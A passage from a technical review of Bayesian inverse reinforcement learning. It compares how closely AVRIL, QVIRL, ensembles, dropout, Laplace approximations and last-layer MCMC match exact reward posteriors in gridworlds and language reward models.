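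Nearly all of AVRIL's means were close to zero, even though the goal was worth 100. This may be because, as Chan and van der Schaar proved, the KL term penalises the square of each implied reward under a standard normal prior. A Q-function needs only modest differences between actions to predict the expert well, so large rewards would increase the penalty without improving predictions much. The exact posterior also covers large rewards, because they explain the demonstrations about as well as small ones.

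The result was very sensitive to $\lambda$. At 0.5, the standard deviation fell below 0.001 on eight of the nine tiles. At 0.1, the posterior essentially returned to the prior. The formula for $v$ explains this pattern. Each tile has one reward but five actions, and the Q-function implies a value of that reward for each action, so $n$ is 5 and the variance reaches zero when $\lambda$ is 0.2. At 0.1, the standard deviation should be about 47, or 71% of the prior's. That is within the range of the MCMC figures, but the demonstrations had almost no effect on it.

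When $\lambda$ is exactly 0.2, the best variance is $\sigma_0 d$, where $d$ is the mismatch between the implied rewards and the mean. A mismatch of 1 gives a standard deviation of 8, while a mismatch of 0.0006 gives 0.2. Small differences in how closely training fits each tile can therefore produce very different widths, which may be why only some tiles collapsed. This calculation counts the KL term once per tile and the consistency term once per action, as the 2024 paper describes. If the code counted both once per action, the collapse would not start until $\lambda$ reached 1, which would not fit the result at 0.5.

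### How QVIRL works

QVIRL keeps a distribution over the Q-values instead of a single estimate. Bajgar and colleagues presented it at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026. In a gridworld where rewards depend only on the tile, the method learns a mean for every state value and a covariance matrix that describes how the values vary together. It then repeats three steps:

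1. Derive the distribution of the rewards from the distribution of the values, using the inverse Bellman equation.
2. Calculate how probable the expert's actions are, averaged over the uncertain Q-values.
3. Adjust the means and covariances to raise the log-probability of the actions minus the KL divergence from the derived rewards to the prior.

No step requires planning, because the method always computes rewards from values. In the nine-tile world, all the values rise and fall together along the ridge between $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the covariance matrix lets the Gaussian cover ridges like this one.

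In larger problems, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short vector, called an embedding, for each state-action pair. The correlation between two Q-values depends on the distance between their embeddings and is close to 1 when the embeddings nearly coincide. Bajgar and colleagues convert distance to correlation with a radial basis function that is always positive, so this version cannot represent negative correlations.

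### Where QVIRL adds error

The inverse Bellman equation subtracts the value of the best next action, which is the maximum of several uncertain quantities. The maximum of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so Bajgar and colleagues use a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two jointly Gaussian variables, the mean and variance of the larger one have exact formulas. The mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Q_1, Q_2)\big] = \mu_1 \Phi(\nu) + \mu_2 \Phi(-\nu) + \omega\, \varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\omega}$$

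where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of $Q_1 - Q_2$, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. For more than two actions, Clark's method treats the maximum of the first two as Gaussian, compares it with the third, and continues in this way.

Clark's method introduces only small errors in the mean and spread. If five actions have independent standard normal Q-values, their maximum has a mean of 1.163 and a standard deviation of 0.669. Clark's method gives 1.164 and 0.648. Bajgar and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of using the distribution of the action with the highest mean, which in this example would give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On their small grid, this approach slightly overestimated the reward on two of the nine tiles and was accurate elsewhere, because in most places one action was clearly best. They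 used Clark's method for the main results.

Forcing the rewards to be Gaussian also removes their skew. On the 2026 three-by-three grid, QVIRL roughly matched the means and variances of the MCMC rewards but not their longer lower tails. It fitted the state values better because their distributions were roughly Gaussian. Bajgar and colleagues suggest transforming the Gaussian to allow for skew, but they have not tested this.

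A less obvious error comes from the likelihood term. The evidence lower bound averages the logarithm of each action's probability over $q$. QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average:

$$\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[p(a \mid s, Q^*)\big] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(a \mid s, Q^*)\big]$$

The first expression penalises spread less, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence, and maximising it would not recover the exact posterior even if that posterior were Gaussian. Bajgar and colleagues describe the objective only as similar to the evidence lower bound.

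The effect is easy to calculate for one reward with prior variance 9 and a single Gaussian measurement that lands on the prior mean. If the measurement has variance 1, the exact posterior variance is 0.9, but the best variance under QVIRL's type of objective is 2.5. If the measurement has variance 10, the two variances are 4.7 and 5.7. So this change tends to make the approximation too wide, mostly where a single action is highly informative. This widening works against the narrowing that variational inference usually causes.

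The average probability has no closed form, so QVIRL approximates it with a formula that shrinks the difference between the means of two Q-values as their uncertainty grows. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and two actions have independent Q-values with variance 1 and means one unit apart. The better action's true average probability is 0.73. The formula gives 0.75, while ignoring the uncertainty would give 0.88. Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with 10,000 simulated draws for two actions and found it reasonably good, though less accurate as the correlation between the actions fell. They had also tried estimating the average by sampling during training, but that was slower and gave worse results.

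### One hundred larger grids

Bajgar and colleagues then compared both methods with MCMC on 100 random eight-by-eight grids. Each tile's reward came from a normal distribution with mean −1 and a spread of 3, which was also the learner's prior. Each tile had a 10% chance of ending the episode, and the 10% of tiles with the highest rewards ended it too. Moves went wrong at random 10% of the time, and $\gamma$ was 0.9. The expert had a $\beta$ of 2, which the learner knew, and provided five demonstrations of five steps each. The 5,000 reference samples for each grid came from ValueWalk.

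Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL in its model-based form and chose the $\lambda$ that brought it closest to the reference on ten other grids. This gave AVRIL an advantage an ordinary user would lack, since choosing $\lambda$ that way requires the exact posterior.

The table shows their results alongside figures for a learner that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior. The prior's figures are calculated, as explained below.

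| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 distance from the reference | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 | about 1.2 at most |
| Coverage of 90% intervals for the true reward | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 | 0.90 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 | −2.52 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals for the expert's action probabilities | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 | about 0.90 |
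| Total variation from the reference's predicted actions | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 | not calculated |

The Wasserstein-1 distance between QVIRL's posterior and the reference was 0.486. This must be an average over single tiles, because sampling noise alone would make a joint distance over 64 rewards much larger. If the exact standard deviation were 3, a distance of 0.486 could come from a standard deviation that is off by about 0.6, or 20%, with the right mean, or from a mean that is off by 0.486 with the right standard deviation. Two independent sets of 5,000 draws from such a distribution would be only about 0.08 apart, so sampling noise explains little of the distance.

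AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Its errors must be uneven, with some true rewards many standard deviations from its mean. If every interval were instead centred correctly but had 43% of the correct width, coverage would still be 52%. With a correct standard deviation of 3, however, the log density would then be about −3.9, far better than the actual −7.6. Uneven errors also fit the three-by-three test, where the distributions collapsed on some tiles but not others. Bajgar and colleagues also saw means biased towards the prior in plots of individual tiles from the larger grids.

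QVIRL had its worst result on predicted actions. On average, the probability it assigned to some set of actions differed from the reference's by about 21 percentage points, although its coverage and log density were almost identical to ValueWalk's.

### How much better than the prior?

QVIRL matched ValueWalk on the log density of the true reward and on both kinds of coverage, but the prior alone nearly matches ValueWalk on these measures too. The prior's log density is −2.52 if its spread of 3 is a standard deviation. If 3 were the variance, the log density would be −1.97, far better than ValueWalk's −2.43. An exact posterior should not do worse than its prior on average, so the published scores support reading 3 as the standard deviation.

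The gap between −2.52 and −2.43, about 0.09 nats per tile, estimates the average KL divergence from the exact posterior to the prior. The log density can reveal a badly overconfident method such as AVRIL, but with a gap this small, it barely distinguishes an excellent posterior from one that is the same as the prior.

The same gap limits how far the prior can be from the reference. Talagrand's inequality bounds the Wasserstein-1 distance to a normal distribution by that distribution's standard deviation times $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With a standard deviation of 3 and a KL divergence of 0.0855, the bound is 1.24. AVRIL's distance of 1.70 is larger, which suggests that a learner that ignored the demonstrations and kept the prior would have been closer to the exact posterior than AVRIL was. The bound is only a rough guide, because the terminal tiles depended on the rewards in a way that the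 learner's model did not include.

AVRIL's 1.70 may partly reflect which values of $\lambda$ the tuning search covered. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, AVRIL returns the prior, so a search that included very small values should have found a setting no worse than the prior. A better-tuned AVRIL might have scored about 1.2 or less, but it could have done so by learning almost nothing.

The missing baseline is a more serious problem for QVIRL. If the demonstrations changed every tile's distribution by a similar amount, the prior's distance from the reference could be close to 1.24, and QVIRL's 0.486 would be a large improvement. If they changed a few tiles substantially and left the rest unchanged, which is plausible when the expert visits at most 25 tiles, the prior's distance could be near 0.5, and QVIRL would have barely improved on it. Reporting the prior's Wasserstein and total variation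 distances, or splitting the results into visited and unvisited tiles, would show how much QVIRL improves on the prior.

### What else limits the comparison

The true prior was Gaussian and the data were scarce, so most exact marginal posteriors were probably still close to Gaussian. These are easy conditions for a Gaussian approximation. In the 2024 grid, which had 50 demonstration steps for nine tiles, the posterior was skewed and had sharp edges. A test with 50 or 100 demonstrations per eight-by-eight grid, or with a Beta prior, would be more demanding, but nobody has yet published one for QVIRL.

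The overlap in authorship matters mainly because a shared mistake could make QVIRL and ValueWalk agree on a wrong posterior. Both methods derive rewards from values, so an error in that conversion might affect both. PolicyWalk derives values from rewards instead, so its agreement with ValueWalk on nine tiles is some evidence against such an error, but Bajgar and colleagues did not repeat that check on the larger grids. An independent group could do so with a long PolicyWalk run on a few of them.

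The modified version of AVRIL had the rules of movement and a tuned $\lambda$, so the lack of either cannot explain its poor result. However, its objective differs from the one Chan and van der Schaar designed for data without known rules, such as hospital records, for which nobody can compute a reference posterior. The collapse at $\lambda = 0.2$ depends on how the modified version counts its terms. Neither version represents uncertainty about Q-values.

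QVIRL's results also apply most directly to the gridworld version. The version for continuous environments learns its correlations through the embeddings, often estimates the next state's value from one observed transition, and adds a coefficient, again called $\lambda$, that weights the KL term against the likelihood. Any of these differences could change the posterior's width. Bajgar and colleagues tested that version's returns and predictions on control tasks and Atari games, where no reference posterior exists.

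### Approximating the likelihood instead

Other researchers have kept a sampler or a full likelihood surface but approximated the likelihood. Two of these studies included gridworlds small enough for a standard or exact method, but neither measured a distance between posteriors.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, considered an observer who does not see the expert's individual steps. In their gridworld, the observer knows only where each trip to a central goal began and how many steps it took, and has to infer the costs of two or three types of terrain. The exact likelihood adds up the probabilities of all paths that fit each observation:

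$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{\xi} P(\text{summary}_i \mid \xi)\, P(\xi \mid \theta)$$

where $\xi$ is a complete path and $\theta$ holds the terrain costs. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tried two substitutes.

The Monte Carlo version simulates paths from the optimal policy for $\theta$ and averages the probability that they would produce each observed summary. It can fail on rare observations. If an observed trip length has a probability of 0.001, 1,000 simulated paths have a 37% chance of including no such trip, which makes the estimated likelihood of the whole dataset zero. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest adding a small constant to prevent this.

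The other substitute, approximate Bayesian computation, simulates a complete set of summaries, measures how much they differ from the observed set, and estimates the probability that the difference falls below a threshold. With a threshold of zero and a measure that detects every difference, this probability would equal the exact likelihood. A higher threshold also counts simulated sets that are only close to the observed one, which generally widens the posterior.

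They compared all three methods on grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 cells. They dropped trips longer than 12 steps to keep the exact calculation feasible, which left 97% and 93% of the observations. Across 30 runs, the methods did not differ significantly in how far the mean of the likelihood was from the true costs, or in how well they predicted the length of new trips. All three did better than random guessing.

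This is evidence that the substitutes locate the costs about as well as the exact method. It is weaker evidence that they are equivalent, since an unpaired comparison of 30 runs would often miss a difference of half a standard deviation. The error of the mean also doesn't measure spread, so a distribution with the right mean and a tenth of the right width would get the same score.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski plotted the three likelihood surfaces side by side. In their example, all three identified the ratio of two terrain costs well but left the overall scale uncertain, so the approximations preserved the main correlation. They compared the surfaces only by eye, although with just two or three unknowns they could have calculated a distance between the normalised surfaces directly. Even the surface labelled exact was partly approximate, because they calculated the likelihood at selected points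 and interpolated between them with a Gaussian process.

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, addressed a different problem, in which the expert provides few demonstrations but the learner also has data from other tasks whose rewards it knows. Their method estimates the likelihood from these training tasks:

$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \sum_{j} w_j(R)\, K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big), \qquad w_j(R) = \frac{K'(R, R_j)}{\sum_\ell K'(R, R_\ell)}$$

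Here $(s_j,a_j)$ is a training step and $R_j$ is the reward function the expert was following. The kernels $K$ and $K'$ are large when their two arguments are similar. The method therefore evaluates a candidate reward using how experts behaved under similar known rewards. It does not need Q-values. A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler draws from the resulting posterior.

Mandyam and colleagues tested KD-BIRL on a two-by-two grid where the fourth tile had a reward of 1 and the others had 0. They plotted its posterior for each tile's reward beside those from AVRIL and a sampled version of Ramachandran and Amir's method. KD-BIRL's posterior was the most concentrated around the true reward. The sampled posterior was also near the true reward but wider, and AVRIL's was almost flat on one tile where the reward should have been near zero.

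The KD-BIRL paper counted greater concentration as better, which is reasonable for a method that uses extra data, but concentration does not measure closeness to an exact posterior. If the sampled posterior was accurate, the prior, the Boltzmann model and the demonstrations justified its width. KD-BIRL's posterior could be narrower because the training tasks supplied real information or because its likelihood was wrong, and the plots do not distinguish between these explanations.

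The two posteriors also use different likelihoods. KD-BIRL estimates how often an expert visits a state and takes an action there, whereas the Boltzmann likelihood models only which action the expert chooses in a given state. Mandyam and colleagues proved that their estimate converges to the true likelihood of the training experts' data as the training set grows, provided that the rewards in the set cover the full reward space. Even then, the KD-BIRL posterior may still differ from the one based on Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood.

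The two-by-two test was far from the limit. One of its two training tasks placed the reward on the first tile, and the other placed it on the second. With the Gaussian kernels and Euclidean distances that Mandyam and colleagues describe, the weights $w_j(R)$ then depend only on the difference between those two tiles' rewards. The likelihood would contain no information about the other two tiles, including the goal, so their posteriors should stay flat under the independent uniform prior. If these were the only training tasks, the published formula does not explain why Mandyam and colleagues report a concentrated posterior at the goal.

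On a five-by-five grid with three training tasks, KD-BIRL's posterior mean correctly put the highest reward in the goal corner but was wrong on some other tiles. Mandyam and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of estimating 25 separate rewards with kernels. For a ten-by-ten grid, they estimated only two weights on the agent's coordinates. With so few unknowns, a researcher could calculate the Boltzmann posterior by numerical integration and measure how far KD-BIRL's posterior is from it.

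## Do ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations cover the exact posterior?

Researchers mostly measure uncertainty in neural reward models with ensembles, and some use dropout or Laplace approximations. The main studies of these methods do not compare them with a reference posterior over rewards, even in a small gridworld, although ValueWalk could produce a thousand effective samples for nine tiles in just over three minutes. The evidence is therefore indirect, coming from calculations in tiny problems and tests of large reward models on held-out data. It suggests that all three methods can miss large parts of the posterior.

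### Why ensemble members disagree

The members of an ensemble start from different random weights. Training makes their predictions agree where the data determine the answer. Elsewhere their predictions stay close to their initial values, so their spread depends not on the prior but on the initialisation, which engineers choose to make training stable.

The earlier problem with two exits makes this easy to calculate (the figures are original, not published results). Each reward has a prior variance of 9, and the demonstrations measure $r_1 - r_2$ as 2, with variance 1. Suppose each ensemble member starts with two random rewards and uses gradient descent to reduce its squared error on the difference. Every step raises one reward and lowers the other by the same amount, so the difference reaches 2 in every member and the sum keeps its starting value.

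| Method | Variance of each reward | Variance of the difference | Variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 4.74 | 0.95 | 18 |
| Ensemble, starting standard deviation 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble, starting standard deviation 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 18 |
| Ensemble with the prior as a penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each member pulled towards its own prior draw | 4.51 | 0.05 | 18 |
| The same, with noise added to the measurement | 4.74 | 0.95 | 18 |

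Starting the ensemble members from the prior gives the sum the right variance but leaves no uncertainty about the difference. Adding the prior to the training objective as an ordinary penalty is worse, because the problem then has a single best solution and every member converges to it. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a different resample of the data, restores some spread in the difference but cannot help with the sum, because no resample contains information about the sum.

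The last row of the table is exact, and it illustrates a result from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018). Each member draws its own rewards $\tilde r$ from the prior and its own noisy measurement $\tilde y$ from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. It then minimises

$$(r_1 - r_2 - \tilde y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}\,\lVert r - \tilde r \rVert^2$$

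The solution has the same sum as the prior draw, and this sum has variance 18. The solution's difference is $(18\tilde y + \tilde d)/19$, where $\tilde d = \tilde r_1 - \tilde r_2$ also has variance 18, so the variance of the difference is $(18^2 + 18)/19^2$, or 0.95. The means and variances match those of the exact posterior, and each member is an independent draw from it. The proof requires a linear model with Gaussian noise. Neither a neural network nor a Boltzmann-rational expert meets this requirement, so the recipe is only a heuristic in practice.

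Reward ensembles often use part of this method. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty methods for reward models trained on people's choices between two chatbot answers. Its ensembles include a penalty that keeps each member near its random starting weights, but those weights come from a standard initialisation scheme, and a hyperparameter search set the penalty's strength, choosing zero for two of the ten base models. A further penalty keeps the predicted rewards centred on zero. Choices between two answers give information only about the difference in their rewards, so each member could otherwise add a different arbitrary constant to its rewards and inflate the ensemble's spread. That constant doesn't matter for chatbot answers, but in a gridworld where episodes can end, removing it would discard real uncertainty.

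Ensembles have an advantage over a single Gaussian because different members can find different explanations of the same behaviour. How many members find each explanation depends on where training started. In the earlier example of two rival explanations with posterior probabilities of 70% and 30%, the members would split evenly if half of the starting points led to each explanation.

### How many members are enough?

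Even a perfect ensemble is a small sample. Suppose that $M$ members are independent draws from the exact posterior, and compare their rewards for one tile with one further draw. Any of the $M+1$ values is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest, so the further draw lies within the members' range with probability

$$\frac{M-1}{M+1}$$

If ensemble members were independent draws from the exact posterior, the range of five members would contain a further draw 67% of the time, and reaching 90% would take nineteen members. Fitting a normal distribution to the members helps somewhat. If the posterior is normal, a nominal 90% interval based on the mean and standard deviation of five draws contains a further draw 79% of the time.

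The width of such an interval also varies greatly between ensembles. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) give the relative error of a variance estimated from $K$ members as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. This error is 71% for five members, and reducing it to 10% would take 201.

Correlations are even harder to estimate. On a grid of 64 tiles, an ensemble of five reward functions can differ from its average in at most four independent directions, so all five agree exactly on at least 60 independent combinations of tile rewards, however uncertain the posterior is about them. The ensemble can also miss an explanation by chance. If two explanations have posterior probabilities of 70% and 30%, five independent draws from the exact posterior will all come from the more probable one 17% of the time.

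These figures are upper limits on what a small ensemble can do, because they are calculated as if each member were an exact, independent draw. Members that share training data and a pretrained network will usually resemble one another more than independent draws would.

### What dropout measures

Dropout switches off random units in one network during training and keeps doing so when the network makes predictions. Each random pattern, called a mask, gives a different reward function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, $\sum_j w_j \phi_j(s)$, and the network scales up the surviving units to keep the average unchanged. The variance across masks is then

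$$\frac{p}{1-p} \sum_j w_j^2\, \phi_j(s)^2$$

where $p$ is the dropout rate. The number of demonstrations does not appear in this formula, so more data can narrow the spread only by changing the weights. If 64 units contribute equally, the standard deviation is 12.5% of the reward at a rate of 0.5, 8% at 0.3 and 1.3% at 0.01.

Published dropout rates vary widely. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used 0.5 in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, and Zhou and Biyik (2026) used 0.3 in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. *RewardUQ* searched between 0.01 and 0.1. An exact posterior has no dropout rate to set, and it narrows as evidence accumulates. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the dropout distribution does not narrow, even with unlimited data.

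The formula can also put the uncertainty in the wrong place. If each tile has its own weight, a dropout rate of 0.5 gives a tile with an estimated reward of 10 a standard deviation of 10, however many demonstrations bear on it. A tile with an estimated reward close to zero gets almost no spread, even if the expert never went near it. Real networks share features between states, which weakens this pattern, but the method still doesn't tie the spread to how much the learner knows.

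### A Gaussian at the most probable reward

A Laplace approximation starts from the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the single most probable reward function. Choi and Kim used this point as the answer in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). The Laplace approximation adds an estimate of uncertainty by fitting a Gaussian to the curvature there:

$$q(R) = \mathcal{N}\big(R_{\text{MAP}},\, H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log p(R \mid D)\,\Big|_{R = R_{\text{MAP}}}$$

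The fit is exact if the posterior is Gaussian. Otherwise it ignores everything except the immediate neighbourhood of the peak.

The hazard in the nine-tile world shows how much that can leave out (again an original calculation). Suppose every reward is known except the hazard's, $h$, which has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Crossing the hazard has a Q-value of $0.9h + 8.1$ and the detour has 6.56. If the expert chooses only between these two routes and $\beta$ is 1, the probability of the detour is

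$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(0.9h + 1.54)}$$

After five demonstrations that all take the detour, the Laplace approximation is centered on the most probable value of $h$, −6.4, and the curvature there gives it a standard deviation of 3.9. Numerical integration gives the exact posterior a mean of −10.6 and a standard deviation of 5.5. The approximation's 90% interval runs from −12.8 to about zero and contains 71% of the exact posterior probability. Nearly all of the remaining 29% is below −12.8, where the hazard is worse.

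A more reliable expert makes the problem worse. With $\beta$ at 5, the likelihood has a sharper edge and the peak moves closer to it. The Laplace approximation has a mean of −3.2 and a standard deviation of 2.6, while the exact posterior's are about −9.4 and 5.7. The error in the mean is especially concerning because it can change the apprentice's policy.

The approximation also describes only one peak, so, like a mean-field fit, it can miss a rival explanation entirely.

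Implementations may depart further from the formula. For a reward model with a linear last layer, the curvature is a sum over comparisons, each weighted by the slope of the logistic function, which is at most 1/4. *RewardUQ* omits these weights to save computation, as some earlier work did. Wherever the data dominate the prior, this makes the variance at least four times too small and the standard deviation at least twice too small. *RewardUQ* then sets the bounds at only half of this standard deviation on either side of the mean, compared with two standard deviations for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout. Even if the standard deviation were right, the narrower interval would hold only 38% of a normal distribution, so it cannot serve as an estimate of a posterior's 90% or 95% range.

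### Running MCMC on the last layer

A researcher can sample the posterior over part of a network instead of approximating it over the whole network. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) proposed doing this for the last layer only, with a method called Bayesian REX, which Brown and colleagues developed further a year later.

The method begins by training a network on the demonstrations, with tasks such as predicting the next frame of a game and the time between two frames. It then freezes everything except the last layer, so the reward becomes $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a fixed vector of 64 features. The evidence consists of rankings between pairs of demonstrations. The probability that somebody prefers trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$ is

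$$\frac{e^{\beta w^\top \Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w^\top \Phi_i} + e^{\beta w^\top \Phi_j}}$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the sum of the features along trajectory $i$. These sums never change, so MCMC over $w$ needs only a few multiplications per step and no planning. With 12 demonstrations of an Atari game and the 66 comparisons between them, Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimate that a single sample from standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics card.

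The samples describe uncertainty about $w$ for one particular set of features. The full variance of a reward also includes uncertainty about the features:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \phi)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\phi\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \phi]\big)$$

Last-layer MCMC estimates the variance inside the first term for the one set of features that pretraining produced, and omits the second term. If the frozen network gives two states the same features, every sample gives them the same reward, so the posterior assigns zero probability to any difference in reward between them. Pretraining and MCMC use the same rankings, so the evidence counts twice. Because $w$ always has length 1, the samples contain no uncertainty about its scale.

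Brown and colleagues tested the posterior by predicting the returns of policies they had not used as demonstrations. One of these, the no-op policy, does nothing for as long as the game allows. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, its predicted mean return was 102.5, while the highest among the four policies trained to play was 57.6. But the fifth percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, so the posterior gave at least 5% probability to the policy being terrible.

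In Seaquest, the posterior predicted a high return for a no-op policy that scored no points. The mean was 2,472 and even the fifth percentile was 843, while no trained policy had a mean above 56. Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing lowered the no-op mean to −322. Frozen features could explain the earlier confidence, because a feature that increases with survival time would make a long idle game look good in nearly every sample. The prior may also have contributed, since it rules out reward functions that give the worst demonstration a negative return, but the test does not separate these causes.

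Brown and colleagues ran the same test with an ensemble of five networks and with 50 dropout masks. In Beam Rider, the ensemble's average predictions were accurate, but its lower bounds ranked the best trained policy far below the weakest. Dropout detected the risk of the no-op policy in two of the five games but often missed it in the other three. Overall, these results favour last-layer MCMC, but the three methods also used different networks or training tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the posterior.

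Another experiment compared Bayesian REX with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on 100 random six-by-six gridworlds, where planning for every candidate reward is practical. The learner knew the four features that determined the rewards, so it lost nothing by freezing them. With 30 optimal demonstrations, the standard method's policy lost 0.006 of return on average and Bayesian REX's lost 0.034. Bayesian REX had to create its own rankings from these demonstrations by treating random behaviour as worse. When given 30 ranked random trajectories instead, it also lost only 0.006. The gap therefore comes from the different likelihoods and data, and the experiment does not measure how much uncertainty a frozen network omits.

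### Comparisons with MCMC outside reward learning

Researchers have made more direct comparisons for neural networks that do other tasks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo over all the weights of a network, which took an enormous amount of computation. Ensembles came closer to the sampler's predictions than mean-field variational inference did.

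*The Neural Testbed* (Osband and colleagues, 2022) used simulated data to test both predictions for single inputs and joint predictions for several inputs. Some popular methods did well on single inputs but poorly on joint predictions. Joint predictions matter for rewards because the uncertainty of a return depends on the correlations between rewards. Zhou and Biyik cite this study among the evidence that dropout approximates posteriors badly.

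Neither result transfers directly to inverse reinforcement learning. In image classification, for example, a label directly describes one input, whereas one action by an expert constrains the rewards of every state the expert could have reached. That leaves many more combinations of rewards undetermined, and an ensemble's spread over those combinations depends on its initialisation.

### Tests on larger reward models

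Developers fit reward models for language to people's choices between two texts, so no planning is involved. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained language model to predict which of two summaries people preferred. Each copy had a new random last layer and its own resample of the data.

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. Disagreement among its members was much less informative about its error. To measure this, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on the full dataset and let it generate the labels, which gave them the true probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and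 0.36 with 42. Training on the comparisons with the most disagreement also worked no better than training on comparisons chosen at random.

An ensemble can be well calibrated and still give poor uncertainty estimates, because calibration, like the total variation distance, concerns only the average prediction. Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model.

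*RewardUQ* covers more methods and newer models. It compares an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight lightly fine-tuned models, dropout with 20 masks, and a Laplace approximation for a linear last layer. The base models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the three training sets had about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap.

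The Laplace approximation scored best in most settings but scored below the small-network ensemble on one training set. Starting from a model already trained to predict preferences made more difference than the choice of method. With the two base models examined most closely, the average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was below 0.1 for every method.

The interval test in *RewardUQ* provides little evidence about whether these methods cover a posterior. It penalises a lower bound only when it is above the observed preference rate, and an upper bound only when it is below. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every comparison would therefore get a perfect score. Bounds with no width would be as well calibrated as the average prediction, which was already fairly good. Consistent with this, the Laplace approximation did well on the test even though its intervals are too narrow by construction.

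Zhou and Biyik come closer to a comparison with MCMC, because one of their baselines samples the network's last layer with the no-U-turn sampler. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, restricts the network's weights to a 200-dimensional subspace and keeps a Gaussian distribution over it. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter linearizes the preference model around the current mean and updates the Gaussian. They tested five methods on 12 simulated control tasks, each with eight initial comparisons and 60 more that the learner either chose or received at random.

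Each method's score is the log-probability it gave to held-out preferences, averaged over the learning curve. The table shows how far each method scored below PreferenceEKF when the learners chose their own comparisons, and how much choosing them improved each method's score.

| Method | Shortfall from PreferenceEKF | Gain from choosing comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0 | 0.01 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.01 | 0.03 |
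| Ensemble of five | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | 0.25 | −0.02 |

The difference between PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC was not statistically significant, but PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes with chosen comparisons and last-layer MCMC took 13 hours. The ensemble gained most from being used to choose its own comparisons, in contrast to Gleave and Irving's result. Zhou and Biyik's ensemble members were small networks with separate random initialisations, so the contrast is consistent with a shared pretrained model removing useful disagreement, but the tasks and the rules for choosing comparisons also differed. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) likewise found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked better than choosing them with dropout.

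In a separate test with three random seeds, adding members also improved the ensemble, raising its final log-probability from −0.52 with five members to −0.31 with 100. Dropout showed no clear trend as the number of masks grew from five to 150, which makes sense if its spread does not represent the posterior.

PreferenceEKF can predict held-out preferences well and still have the wrong posterior width. Zhou and Biyik tuned the variances of the prior and the answer noise for performance, and report that the results were sensitive to both. They fixed the noise variance at 0.07, but an answer about two equally good options has a variance of 0.25. By this calculation, the filter treats such an answer as at least 3.6 times as informative as it is, which makes the posterior too narrow in the directions that close comparisons measure.

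The large differences in fit also had little effect on behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the average reward from each method, all of the policies reached similar returns. Shin and colleagues found that on some benchmarks of this kind, replacing every reward with zero often works as well as using the true rewards, so those benchmarks cannot reveal a bad reward model. Zhou and Biyik checked for this by training on zero rewards, and these policies did worse in most of their tasks. The rewards therefore generally mattered, but averaging them had removed the spread, where the methods differed most.

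## Which posterior errors can change a decision?

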